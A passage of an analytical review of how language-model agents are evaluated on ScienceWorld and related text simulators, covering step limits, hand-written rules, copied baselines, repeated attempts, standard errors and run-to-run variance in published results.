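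The experiments support the first of these complaints well, at least for TextWorld. They don't test the last one, that help hides differences between models, because both use a single model. Testing it would require giving the same help to a weak and a strong model and checking whether the gap between them shrinks.

Cui and colleagues' criticism of BALROG is also too strong by their own definitions. They list its help as command formats and rules, which count as domain information because an agent could discover them by playing. Ma and colleagues changed AgentBoard's ScienceWorld tasks to make every subgoal necessary, though the tasks may still have become easier.

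### Step limits of 30, 50 and 100

The step limit is how many commands the agent may use before the episode ends. Liu and colleagues set it at 30 and Wang and colleagues at 100. Cui and colleagues used 50 in their training experiment and 100 in their main test. The ready-made solutions (walkthroughs) in TALES average 41.67 commands for ScienceWorld, based on one test variation of each of the 30 task types. An agent following a walkthrough of that length would be about 12 commands short with a limit of 30, but would have about 8 to spare with a limit of 50 and 58 with a limit of 100.

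On the 12 task types that Lin and colleagues classify as long (changes of state, growing plants, forces, genetics and the melting point of an unknown substance), a limit of 30 steps would usually stop even an agent that copied the expert exactly, and a limit of 50 often would too. The agent would keep its partial credit, so a reader might conclude from its score that it understood only half of the experiment. Liu and colleagues left out these 12 task types, which makes their limit more reasonable. If an evaluator used the same limit on all 30 task types, the scores would partly reflect the limit rather than the agent's ability.

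The limit may also matter for some of the 18 task types they kept. EMPO² did worst on measuring the melting point of a known substance, mixing secondary colours and identifying the life stages of a plant. Before blaming the agent, an evaluator should check whether the expert solutions for these variations fit into 30 commands. The *TALES* page on PyPI gives a command for replaying a walkthrough, using the text adventure Zork as an example. Running it on ScienceWorld should give one solution length per task type, and the expert solutions from Wang and colleagues would give one for every variation.

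These lengths are only a guide. Expert solutions follow standard methods, and an agent might find a shorter way, but one that first has to search for its materials will often need more commands than the expert.

Cui and colleagues chose a limit of 100 commands to give agents time to make mistakes and correct them, without letting a random agent succeed by luck. They also ran seven models once each with a limit of 300. In ScienceWorld, the extra commands made little difference. The best models were already close to the maximum after 100 commands, and the weaker ones showed no consistent improvement. A limit of 100 therefore seems to be enough for language models in this set-up, but we can't infer from these runs how much a limit of 30 lowers scores.

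An evaluator can find out how the step limit affects the score without extra runs by setting a high limit and saving the score after every command. A single run of 100 commands then also gives the scores at 30 and 50. Cui and colleagues similarly ran two models for 500 commands on a set of human-written games and also reported their scores after 100. Their software can also replay a finished episode and let the model continue from its last step. The method works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, since an agent that knows it has 30 commands left may take risks it would otherwise avoid. An agent trained with a limit of 30 may also behave oddly after the thirtieth command, because it never got that far in training.

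Two agents with the same step limit can differ greatly in how much they can reason, because token limits also vary. Liu and colleagues allow their agent 32 tokens per reply, roughly two dozen words, which is enough for a command but leaves little room for reasoning. Some models in TALES can use up to 1,024 tokens to reason before they act.

### Rejected commands and restarts

The effect of a 50-step limit also depends on whether the simulator counts rejected commands as steps. In TALES, weaker models waste many of their steps on commands that don't work. In the 2022 experiments, the simulator didn't count invalid commands, so Wang and colleagues restarted a training episode for KG-A2C or CALM if the agent was stuck on invalid commands for 100 steps.

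Counting rejected commands towards the step limit penalises an agent for not knowing the simulator's wording. If the simulator rejects 40% of an agent's commands, a limit of 50 allows 30 accepted commands when rejections count, and 50 accepted commands out of about 83 attempts when they don't. The penalty grows as the limit shrinks, but it doesn't affect an agent that picks from a list of valid commands. Reporting the share of rejected commands would let readers judge how many steps were lost to wording.

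Restarts let an agent recover from mistakes. TALES otherwise gives the agent very little help, but it lets the agent reset a ScienceWorld task by typing a command. Cui and colleagues consider this especially important because some mistakes make a task impossible to complete. However, as with Reflexion's repeated attempts, an agent that picked the wrong answer box can pick the other one next time. If the task is the same after the reset and the evaluator records the highest score, the agent gets full marks without doing the experiment.

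Agents that get more help don't always have higher published scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model of EMPO², averages 12.6 on ScienceWorld in TALES, where it gets almost no advice, and -61.3 before training in the study by Liu and colleagues. The two studies use different tasks, but most of the gap probably comes from their rules for failure. Liu and colleagues subtract points for a terminal failure, while TALES uses a scale that starts at 0 and lets the agent try again. Evaluators who allow restarts should log each one so that they can also report the score from the first attempt.

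### When help is justified

Giving an agent help, such as the simulator's command formats, can make a test more informative. A researcher testing whether a model can plan an experiment has little interest in whether it can guess that the simulator expects "connect battery anode to blue wire terminal 1". The command formats serve the same purpose as the manual people get with laboratory software. Without them, a low score could come from bad planning or from bad guesses about wording.

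Giving the agent help also makes it possible to compare training methods on small models, which are the ones most researchers can afford to train. If every version of a model scores close to zero, an evaluator can't tell which method works better. The imitation models of 2022 scored close to zero until Wang and colleagues added the filter.

Cui and colleagues would reply that finding out how an unfamiliar environment works is a skill an agent needs. They accept giving the agent help, but want researchers to document it and compare the result with a version that has as little help as possible. The disagreement is mostly about purpose. Someone choosing an agent for unfamiliar software should want it to discover the commands itself, while someone studying experimental reasoning can reasonably supply them.

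For most evaluations of experimental reasoning, a sensible default is to give the agent the command formats but withhold the list of valid commands, the locations of objects and any list of focus targets that narrows down the answer. If a method needs more help, every agent in the comparison should get the same help. Running at least one agent with and without the extra help is also worthwhile, because the effect can be large and, as in ScienceWorld, the opposite of what one would expect.

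The table compares the settings in four studies, with separate rows for the two set-ups that Cui and colleagues used. Dashes mark settings that the comparison leaves out.

| Study | List of valid commands | Other help | Step limit | Do rejected commands count? | Can the agent try again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | For three of five agents | Templates and extracted objects for KG-A2C | 100 | No | No |
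| Lin and colleagues | – | Worked examples from training variations | – | – | Only Reflexion, up to four rounds |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Two worked examples, command formats, inventory, permitted focus targets | 30 | – | No |
| Cui and colleagues, main test | No | Suggestion to type "help" | 100 | Yes | Yes, by resetting |
| Cui and colleagues, training experiment | In one of three versions | Help text in another version | 50 | – | – |

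## Comparing methods built on different base models and hand-written rules

Agent software often includes hand-written rules that help the agent by blocking or replacing some of the language model's commands. Developers also build the whole system around one base model. A team that re-runs the method later must decide whether to keep the rules and the base model, which can change the result.

Retrospex, an agent that Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, originally used Flan-T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, and two hand-written rules on ScienceWorld. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* compares all its methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about nine times as many parameters, so Liu and colleagues re-ran Retrospex on that model. They also left out the rules. In this version, Retrospex averaged 33.8, compared with 33.2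 for GRPO and 75.9 for EMPO².

### How Retrospex chooses a command

Retrospex first trains its language model to imitate recorded episodes. It also uses a separate model, called a value function, to estimate how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it gives a particular command in a particular situation. This estimate is called a Q-value.

Retrospex trains its value function only on recorded episodes, without trying commands in the simulator. A value function trained this way can easily overrate commands that nobody tried, because the recordings contain no evidence about them. Retrospex avoids this problem during training by using implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for commands that appear in the recordings.

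When the agent plays, the language model proposes commands and Retrospex rescores them using their Q-values. In *QLASS* (2025), a related method, the agent samples several commands at each step and carries out the one with the highest Q-value.

Suppose an agent in the hallway has to turn on a red light bulb. The language model might rank "focus on red light bulb" highest because the task description mentions that step first. If this mistake led to a score of -100 in the recordings, the value function should give that command a low value and move "go to workshop" ahead of it. The result still depends on the base model, because rescoring can't help if the language model never proposes going to the workshop.

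### The two rules and the re-run

Retrospex's first rule skips any focus action unless the agent has repeated it three times or the task description mentions it. The second replaces walking from room to room with teleporting.

The focus rule matters most when the agent has to find the answer itself. A task to find an animal doesn't name a particular one, so the rule would skip a stray "focus on picture" unless the agent kept issuing it. If that command would have ended the episode at -100 and the agent goes on to score 40, the rule has raised its score by 140 points. The rule would not have prevented the failure with the red light bulb, because the task description names the bulb.

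Teleporting mainly saves steps, which can matter a lot with the 30-step limit that Liu and colleagues set for GRPO and EMPO². They don't report the step limit for Retrospex.

For the re-run, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen on the episodes released by the Retrospex project and kept the project's value function unchanged. The re-run changed the base model and dropped the hand-written rules at the same time. If the new version does worse than the original, the cause may be the missing rules or a poor match between the new model and the rest of the system. If it does equally well, a better model may have made up for the missing rules. Liu and colleagues don't print the original score next to theirs, but even the exact difference between the two could not separate these effects.

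Lin and colleagues saw only marginal improvements when they tried larger versions of Flan-T5 as the small model in SwiftSage. They suggest that the simulator's language is too simple to need more parameters. The larger imitation model from 2022 did worse than the smaller one.

The old value function may also fit the new agent badly. If agents teleported in the recorded episodes, the function was trained on few examples that showed the value of walking into the hallway. Retraining it on episodes in which agents walk would show whether this is the problem.

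The re-run of Retrospex may understate how well the approach performs. Lin and colleagues also tested SwiftSage's small model by itself, a Flan-T5-Large trained by imitation with no value function. Its published scores average 58.3 on the 18 task types that Liu and colleagues used, 24.5 points more than the re-run. The two studies used different training data and may have scored failures differently, so the gap is a reason to check the re-run but can't show what went wrong.

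### The results by task type

Liu and colleagues report these average returns, all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model:

| Task type | Untrained | Reflexion | Retrospex, no rules | GRPO | EMPO² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing chemicals | -42.0 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 12.4 | 42.7 |
| Mixing a secondary paint colour | -33.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 7.1 | 33.3 |
| Mixing a tertiary paint colour | -33.9 | 36.9 | 7.6 | 42.6 | 39.2 |
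| Finding an animal | -58.2 | 39.5 | 25.9 | 72.4 | 100.0 |
| Finding a living thing | -65.1 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 68.7 | 100.0 |
| Finding a non-living thing | -35.9 | 4.8 | 89.1 | 24.7 | 100.0 |
| Finding a plant | -47.1 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 46.2 | 100.0 |
| Life stages of a plant | -48.9 | 9.2 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 36.2 |
| Life stages of an animal | -50.7 | 33.8 | 11.0 | 39.5 | 56.3 |
| Longest-lived animal | -51.8 | 44.6 | 55.0 | 78.2 | 100.0 |
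| Longest-lived, then shortest-lived | -56.2 | 34.1 | 38.0 | 62.3 | 100.0 |
| Shortest-lived animal | -56.8 | 6.1 | 67.0 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| Powering a component | -90.0 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 15.1 | 94.3 |
| Powering a component, renewable or not | -85.0 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 24.6 | 92.6 |
| Conductivity, named substance | -86.9 | 13.2 | 60.0 | 27.8 | 89.5 |
| Conductivity, unknown substance | -81.7 | 2.6 | 65.5 | 9.5 | 71.4 |
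| Melting point, known substance | -97.5 | 11.4 | 26.5 | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| Using a thermometer | -83.7 | 0.9 | 32.5 | 7.6 | 82.7 |
| **Average** | **-61.3** | **17.1** | **33.8** | **33.2** | **75.9** |

EMPO² beats this version of Retrospex on all 18 task types, though only by about one point on the melting point task. Retrospex and GRPO are tied on average, but each scores higher on nine task types, and the gap between them averages 28 points per task type. Retrospex leads by 64 points on finding a non-living thing, while GRPO leads by 48 points on finding a living one.

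Retrospex scores below Reflexion on five task types, and GRPO never does. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that learning by trial and error in the simulator generalises better to new variations than learning from recordings. The missing focus rule could explain part of the pattern, since two of the five tasks are finding an animal and finding a living thing, where the task description doesn't name the object. It can't explain all of it, because the agent also has to choose the object when finding a non-living thing, and Retrospex scored 89.1 on that task. Failure rates for each task type would show how often a wrong focus action caused a failure.

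### Did every agent get the same hint and the same scoring?

Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the prompt for Retrospex included the list of permitted focus targets that GRPO and EMPO² had. If it didn't, Retrospex lost its protection against wrong focus actions while the other two methods kept theirs. If it did, the list may have partly made up for the missing rule.

Removing the teleporting rule probably made the comparison fairer. In the published examples, the agent trained with EMPO² walks from room to room, so a version of Retrospex that could teleport would have had an advantage unrelated to how it learned.

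It is also unclear whether all five columns count failures in the same way. Liu and colleagues write that failed tasks produce negative rewards, which suggests one convention for the whole table, but only the untrained model has any negative averages. Reflexion's result on mixing secondary paint colours is especially odd because Reflexion is built on the same untrained model, yet it averages exactly 0.0, with a reported spread of 0.0.

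Its notes may have prevented every fatal mistake without helping the agent earn any points. A simpler explanation is that failures in this column count as 0, so an agent that failed every time would get the same result. The table alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The tie between Retrospex and GRPO depends on how each score counts failures. If Retrospex's score counts them as 0 and GRPO's counts them as -100, changing GRPO's failures to 0 could raise its average to as much as 67, far ahead of Retrospex. EMPO² would still beat Retrospex with failures counted as 0, because it would average at least 76 and Retrospex at most 67, whichever convention Retrospex's published score used.

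The re-run therefore gives good evidence that EMPO² beats Retrospex's learning method when both use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Retrospex has no rules. It does not show how EMPO² compares with the complete Retrospex system, or whether Retrospex without its rules really matches GRPO.

### A two-by-two test

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the rules, an evaluator needs to test both models with and without the rules. These scores are invented to show why all four combinations are necessary:

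| Invented scores | Rules on | Rules off |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 50 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44 | 34 |

Comparing only the original system with the stripped re-run shows a fall from 50 to 34, but not how much of it is due to the rules. That estimate depends heavily on which change we make first. If we change the model first, the score falls by 6 points, and removing the rules lowers it by another 10. If we remove the rules first, the score falls by 30 points, and the new model then raises it by 14.

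The answers differ because the rules add 30 points to the old model and only 10 to the new one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. In this example, the new model might make fewer wrong focus actions even without the rule, so the rule would have fewer to prevent.

How much a method helps can depend on the base model. *Sub-goal Distillation* trained one model to write subgoals and another to choose commands that achieve them. With Flan-T5-Large, this did much better than imitation without subgoals. With the two smaller sizes of Flan-T5, imitation without subgoals did slightly better, so a team that tried only those sizes could have reported that subgoals don't help.

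The most useful missing combination for Retrospex would require no further training. Liu and colleagues already have a trained Qwen model and a value function, so they could switch the rules back on and repeat the test. All four combinations would need the same test variations, step limit and failure convention. Switching the focus rule and teleporting on and off separately would show which rule matters, but it would require eight combinations.

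The rules only intercept commands, so they could be added to the other agents too. If the focus rule raised Retrospex's score by 20 points and EMPO²'s by one, that would suggest EMPO² had learned to avoid the mistakes the rule prevents. If it raised both scores equally, EMPO² would still benefit from the rule, which takes only a few lines of code.

### Are the rules part of the method?

Liu and colleagues removed the rules so that the evaluation "better reflects the agent's inherent capabilities". The argument for this is strong if the question is how well an agent learns, because a mediocre learning method with clever rules can beat a better one without them, and readers may then credit the learning method for the result. Rules written for one simulator are also unlikely to work in another. A rule about the focus action, for example, would be useless in a real laboratory.

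Hand-written rules can be part of a method's design. Less effort may have gone into teaching Retrospex to avoid wrong focus actions because it had a rule for that. Removing the rule would then test an agent that nobody proposed. Someone choosing software for a laboratory would also want each system in its best form, and would be unlikely to object to a safety check because a person wrote it.

In practice, the dispute is largely about how results are labeled. A table can include Retrospex without its rules if the column heading says so, and a second column with the rules on would let readers compare complete systems. Neither side can defend applying a different standard to each agent. A list of permitted focus targets in the prompt is also a hand-written aid, even though the model has to read it and can ignore it. If GRPO and EMPO² had that list and Retrospex had neither the list nor its rule,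 the comparison did not isolate the learning method or compare complete systems.

### Large prompted models against small trained ones

Lin and colleagues compared SwiftSage with three agents that rely on prompting alone: ReAct, Reflexion and SayCan, which asks the language model for several candidate commands and ranks the valid commands by their similarity to those candidates. Lin and colleagues ran all four agents with GPT-4 and again with the weaker GPT-3.5, and they also tested SwiftSage's small model on its own:

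| Agent | With GPT-4 | With GPT-3.5 | No large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftSage | 84.7 | 62.2 | 49.2 |
| Reflexion | 45.3 | 23.4 | – |
| ReAct | 36.4 | 19.8 | – |
| SayCan | 33.8 | 25.2 | – |

SwiftSage scores much higher than the prompted agents with either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but its small model was trained on about 62,000 expert decisions from the same 30 task types. The prompted agents were given one or two complete solutions from the task type at hand, with subgoals marked for ReAct and Reflexion. On its own, the small model scored higher than any of the prompted agents with GPT-4, so training on expert solutions probably explains much of SwiftSage's lead. Adding GPT-4 to the small model raised the score by 35.5 points, and adding GPT-3.5 raised it by 13.0.

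SwiftSage also has its own rules. The small model may not use a focus action until the agent has consulted the large model, and the large model takes over after five steps without reward. This second rule makes the agent depend on the simulator's score while it works. Lin and colleagues mention no such rules for the prompted agents. Testing ReAct with the same focus rule, or SwiftSage without it, would show how much of the gap between them comes from avoiding fatal mistakes.

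Lin and colleagues conclude from the results with GPT-3.5 that SwiftSage is more robust to a weaker model. SwiftSage lost 27% of its score, compared with 46% for ReAct and 48% for Reflexion. It lost the most points of the four methods, 22.5, because it started with the highest score. SayCan was slightly more robust than SwiftSage on both measures, losing 25% of its score, but it scored much lower.

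Small agents can also depend on a large model that is used only to prepare their training data. *Sub-goal Distillation* used ChatGPT to divide expert solutions into labelled subgoals, then trained a 770-million-parameter model on them. The finished agent averaged 65.4 without calling ChatGPT, which makes it cheap to run. Its score still reflects what ChatGPT and the expert solutions contributed, so it isn't evidence that a small model can work out the experiments for itself. The fairest comparison is with the paper's model of the same size trained on expert solutions without the labels, which averaged 46.3.

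The comparison of Retrospex with EMPO² has a similar imbalance. Although both agents used the same base model, Retrospex learned from other agents' recorded episodes, while EMPO² learned from its own attempts in the simulator, with two worked examples in the prompt. A study can't always give both agents the same training, because Retrospex is designed to learn from recordings, but it can report how many demonstrations and simulator episodes each agent used.

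### Scores copied from other papers

Re-running every earlier method is expensive, so many studies copy published scores, often from Lin and colleagues. In their results, an agent that failed irrecoverably kept its last non-negative score, as their appendix confirms. Copying those numbers into a table that scores such failures as -100 therefore gives the older agents an advantage.

Copying scores from earlier papers can also mix base models in a comparison. Nguyen and Shareghi (2024), in *One STEP at a time*, introduced STEP, an agent that plans one subtask at a time and learns from earlier attempts. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and it averaged 67.4 on 18 task types. They used the same model to re-run CLIN, an earlier agent that keeps notes about which actions are necessary for which results, and it averaged 57.2. But they copied the scores for ReAct, Reflexion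 and SayCan from the GPT-4 experiments.

STEP's 10-point lead over CLIN comes from a comparison with the same base model and scoring rule. Its larger leads over the agents whose scores were copied mix differences in method, model and number of attempts. Nguyen and Shareghi also tested STEP without its planner, and its average fell by 10.9 points, to about CLIN's level. That test is better evidence for the planner than any comparison with the copied scores.

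Copying baseline scores can also introduce errors. *Sub-goal Distillation* labels its copied baselines as GPT-3.5 results. This is correct for the overall averages, but the scores it gives for SayCan, ReAct and Reflexion on two task types match the GPT-4 results. On the conductivity of named substances, it lists SayCan at 99.6, when SayCan's GPT-3.5 score was 22.0. The error doesn't favor the paper's own agent, which scored 5.6 on that task, but it would mislead readers about how well SayCan performs with GPT-3.5.

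The choice of which scores to copy can also change which method ranks higher. The paper's agent beats SwiftSage by 3 points when SwiftSage uses GPT-3.5 but trails it by 19 when it uses GPT-4. Comparing with the GPT-3.5 version is defensible because the same family of models produced the subgoal labels, but the agent is better than SwiftSage only in that comparison.

### Equal settings and equal tuning

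Liu and colleagues trained GRPO and EMPO² with the same settings, including the learning rate and the number of attempts in each group. That prevents one method from winning because it happened to get, say, a better learning rate, but it doesn't guarantee that both performed as well as they could. If developers choose the settings while working on the new method, those settings may not suit the old one.

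The EMPO² experiments on WebShop used settings from the paper that introduced GiGPO. EMPO² still beat GiGPO there, with an average score of 88.3 against 86.2, so settings chosen for EMPO² can't explain that result. For ScienceWorld, the EMPO² paper doesn't explain how the shared settings were chosen. Retrospex was tuned separately, but only in its imitation stage.

A fair alternative is to give each method the same tuning budget, for example ten short training runs scored on the development set, and then test each one's best configuration. The budget should also cover work on hand-written rules. If a developer spends a week improving the new method's prompt and an afternoon getting the old method to run, the difference in their scores partly reflects the extra time spent on the new one.

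### Counting the best of several attempts

Some agents are meant to try again and learn from their mistakes, so an evaluator has to decide which attempt counts. Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *CLIN*, gave their agent up to five attempts at each variation and stopped as soon as it scored 100. With GPT-4, it averaged 48.6 on the first attempt and 62.2 on the last.

The CLIN paper's abstract reports a 23-point lead over Reflexion, based on CLIN's final score and a Reflexion score of 39.4 copied from another source. On its first attempt, CLIN led by 9 points, although the Reflexion agent had already completed up to four rounds.

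This rule keeps every complete success, but not always the best partial score. On the thermometer task, CLIN's average fell from 25.2 on the first attempt to 14.3 at the end, which could not happen if the best attempt counted. Nguyen and Shareghi instead ran STEP and CLIN for five episodes per variation and counted the highest score. If an episode ended in failure, they used the highest score the agent had reached before the mistake.

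Repeated attempts raise the score even if an agent learns nothing. An agent that solves a variation 20% of the time has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. On the friction task, where the agent answers by focusing on one of two inclined planes, guessing would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. Nguyen and Shareghi noticed agents solving this task by chance and left such cases out of a chart of the best runs. They don't mention leaving them out of the average scores.

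To measure what an agent learns between attempts, an evaluator can give it the same five attempts but erase its memory after each one. Any advantage of the version with memory then comes from its notes rather than the extra chances. Majumder and colleagues measured this another way, by letting CLIN practise a task in ten training versions of the house and then giving it a single attempt in a new one. It averaged 52.7, compared with 48.6 without the practice. This 4-point gain is much smaller than the 14-point gain from repeated attempts, but extra chances at the same puzzle can't explain it.

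## How many episodes and training runs a result needs

If a team repeated its whole study, every score would differ slightly. The new test might use other task variations, some of them easier. The language model might choose different commands in the same room, because it usually picks words partly at random. A second training run with identical settings would produce a different agent, and the simulator might describe the same room differently. Each of these differences needs its own remedy. For example, testing an agent on a thousand more variations would not show how the next training run would turn out.

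### What 20 episodes can establish

The standard error of an average is the typical distance between that average and the value that unlimited testing would give. For a success rate p measured over n independent episodes, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). An agent that solves half of 20 episodes has a standard error of √(0.25/20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. The true rate is usually within two standard errors of the measured rate, so this agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%.

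If every success scores 100 and every failure -100, the standard error is 22 points, compared with 11 points for the success rate. The precision is the same because a 10-point difference in success rate becomes a 20-point difference in score. For averages in the middle of each scale, these are the largest possible standard errors. Partial credit moves scores away from the extremes and makes the error smaller.

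Averaging over 18 equally weighted task types, with 20 episodes each, divides the errors by √18, to about 2.6 points on the narrow scale and 5.3 on the wide one. The error in the gap between two such averages is √2 times as large, so it is at most 7.5 points on the wide scale. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, EMPO² leads GRPO by 42.7 points, almost six times that error, so luck in the test episodes can't explain the lead.

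Twenty episodes per method may be too few to compare scores on a single task type. GRPO scored 3.4 points higher than EMPO² on mixing tertiary paint colours, but with that many episodes, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 29 points.

### Why repeated attempts count for less

Running each of 20 variations five times provides less evidence than running 100 different variations once each. Suppose an agent always solves ten of the variations and never solves the other ten. The four extra attempts at each variation only repeat the first result, so the standard error of the success rate is still 11 points. Calculating it with n = 100 episodes would incorrectly give 5 points.

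Real agents are less predictable than that. If an agent has an 80% chance on half of all variations and a 20% chance on the rest, its success rate is 50%, and the standard error depends on how the evaluator uses the episodes:

| Variations | Attempts at each | Episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.7 points |
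| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |

Even unlimited attempts at 20 variations give a less precise result than one attempt at each of 100. Repeated attempts are useful when a task type has no test variations left, or when the evaluation is meant to measure how reliably an agent solves one particular experiment.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next word, removes most of the randomness in its answers but also changes what the test measures. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its agents both ways, with one greedy episode and three randomly sampled ones per variation. The paper's method, WM-PPO, led its strongest rival on ScienceWorld by 6.5 points with greedy decoding and by 2.2 with sampling. One version of another rival solved 6.0% of variations with greedy decoding and 30.8% with sampling. A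 study should therefore state which kind of decoding it used and use the same kind for every agent.

### Testing two agents on the same variations

When two agents attempt the same variations, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. Suppose both agents solve 40 of 100 variations, both fail another 40, A alone solves 15, and B alone solves 5. A leads by 55% to 45%. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a standard error of 7.0 points for the 10-point lead, so the lead could easily be chance. But only the 20 variations that one agent solved and the other failed help show which is better, and A solved 15 of those. The paired standard error is 4.4 points.

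Gao and colleagues provide a real example from ALFWorld, the simulator of household chores. A partly trained agent proposed four commands at each step. It succeeded in 56.9% of 274 games when it carried out the most common proposal, and in 70.4% of the same games when it carried out the proposal whose result looked most promising. The standard error of this 13.5-point gain was 2.8 points. If each rule had been tested on a separate set of 274 games, the standard error would have been about 4.1 points, and reducing it to 2.8 would have taken about 580 games per rule. Testing both rules on the same games therefore reduced the standard error about as much as doubling the test set would have, without requiring any extra games.

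To use pairing, an evaluator has to save every episode's result and variation number. Two published averages aren't enough, even if both studies used the same variations.

Ni and colleagues extended pairing in their tests of agents that stop reasoning early. They stored the model's replies in a shared tree, so agents with different stopping rules read the same text and received the same replies as long as their stopping decisions matched. Any difference in score therefore came from a difference in stopping. However, the tree holds only one random sample of replies, and a different rule could score better on another sample.

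### How far apart training runs can be

Gao and colleagues published the result of every run for each method that they trained more than once. Their baseline is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that learns to estimate the chance of success from each situation. PPO-160 and PPO-256 play 160 and 256 episodes in each round of training. WM-PPO adds a model that predicts what each possible command would do, and Q-PPO estimates the value of commands without predicting their results. These are the shares of test games solved with greedy decoding:

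| Simulator | Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | PPO-160 | 70.1 | 52.2 | 68.2 | 63.5 |
| ALFWorld | Q-PPO | 85.8 | 92.7 | 74.8 | 84.4 |
| ALFWorld | WM-PPO | 88.3 | 87.6 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| ScienceWorld | PPO-160 | 40.5 | 37.7 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| ScienceWorld | PPO-256 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 43.8 |
| ScienceWorld | WM-PPO | 54.9 | 53.5 | 50.4 | 52.9 |

A team that trained Q-PPO only once might have reported that it beats WM-PPO on ALFWorld by at least 4 points or that it loses by at least 11, depending on the run. The scores of the three PPO-160 runs on ALFWorld span 18 points, far more than chance would produce in a 274-game test. Part of that spread arose because the agents were still improving when Gao and colleagues measured them. After more training, the same three runs scored between 80.3% and 89.8%.

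The table may understate the variation, since every run started from the same partly trained model. Runs that differed from the beginning could end up further apart.

Reusing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, did not make training repeatable either. Gao and colleagues repeated the first PPO-256 run on ScienceWorld with its original seed and got 40.8% instead of 33.8%. Two other repeats came closer to their original scores. WM-PPO got 85.8% instead of 87.6% on ALFWorld, and a simpler version of it got 44.4% instead of 44.0% on ScienceWorld. A likely cause is that graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change a word, then a command, and then what the agent learns from that episode.

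Gao and colleagues counted only the first run of each seed. Without such a rule, a team could report whichever run it preferred. If the 40.8% run replaced the 33.8% one, WM-PPO's lead over PPO-256 would shrink from 9.2 points to 6.8.

Wang and colleagues reported low variance between seeds in 2022, but their best agent averaged only 0.17 out of 1, and agents that fail almost every task score low in every run. They also averaged over late measurements, which smoothed out fluctuations. Their result is therefore weak evidence that scores will be stable between runs for language models that solve half of the tasks.

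Variation between runs also limits what a significance test can show. Gao and colleagues tested WM-PPO's 9.2-point lead over PPO-256 by comparing results game by game, and found p < 0.001. That is strong evidence that these particular trained agents differ, but the evidence that the training method would do better in future runs comes from only three runs of each method. The standard error of the lead, calculated from those runs, is 5.2 points, so the lead is less than two standard errors. All three WM-PPO runs beat all three PPO-256 runs, but this would happen by chance one time in 20 if the methods were equally good.

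The 13.6-point lead over PPO-160 is much more certain, with a standard error of 1.6 by the same calculation. The 6.5-point lead over SO-PPO, the strongest competing method, is the least certain of the three, despite a p-value of 0.004, because Gao and colleagues report only one run of SO-PPO at its chosen setting.

### What "±" can mean

A number after "±" might be a standard deviation, which measures how far individual results lie from their average, or a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is. More testing shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. Either can refer to episodes, training runs or repeated tests, so readers can't interpret the number unless the paper states what varies.

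For the chemical-mixing task, Liu and colleagues report -42.0 ± 38.0 for the untrained model, 12.4 ± 3.5 for GRPO and 42.7 ± 12.4 for EMPO². The three ± values probably don't measure the same thing, so the drop from 38.0 to 3.5 may not mean that GRPO training made the agent ten times more consistent.

The 38.0 is almost certainly the standard deviation of single episodes, some of which ended at -100. It is too large to be the standard error of 20 independent episodes, which is never more than about 22 on this scale. GRPO's 3.5 looks too small to be a standard deviation of single episodes. One episode at -100 among 20 would push the standard deviation to at least 25, and one complete success would push it to nearly 20, so GRPO would have had to avoid both. On finding an animal, GRPO has 72.4 ± 6.8. If 6.8 were the standard deviation of single episodes, no more than one of the 20 could have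 scored 100. The figures for the trained agents are more likely to describe averages, perhaps from several training runs. Liu and colleagues mention three random seeds for their WebShop results but don't define the ± sign for ScienceWorld.

The strength of EMPO²'s 30.3-point lead over GRPO on this task depends on the answer:

| If "±" is | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
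| The standard deviation of 20 episodes | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| The standard deviation of three training runs | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Already the standard error | 12.9 | 2.4 |

A caption can prevent confusion about "±" by defining it. Ni and colleagues state in theirs that "±" is the standard deviation between training runs, and they mark the rows where it is instead a bootstrap standard error. The bootstrap recalculates the average many times on random resamples of the questions. For their agent tests, they add that it leaves out variation between runs.

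### When the simulator does not repeat itself

Gao and colleagues treat ScienceWorld as deterministic, meaning that the same commands in the same variation always lead to the same result. They relied on this during training, where they tried a different command halfway through an episode by restarting the variation and replaying the earlier commands.

Repeating an episode exactly may take some care. ScienceWorld runs on the Java virtual machine, which can give each object in a program an identity hash, a number that may change whenever the program restarts. Ni and colleagues set this number to a constant so that their episodes would replay exactly. This probably mattered because programs sometimes store objects in an order that depends on their hashes. If a room description lists the same stove and fridge in a different order, the language model receives a different prompt and may choose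 a different command, even with greedy decoding.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a similar problem with recorded attempts at repairing real software. Only 70 of 94 replayed exactly, partly because of random tokens and the order of hash-based structures. The study dropped the attempts that didn't match, since continuing from a changed state would have measured a different history.

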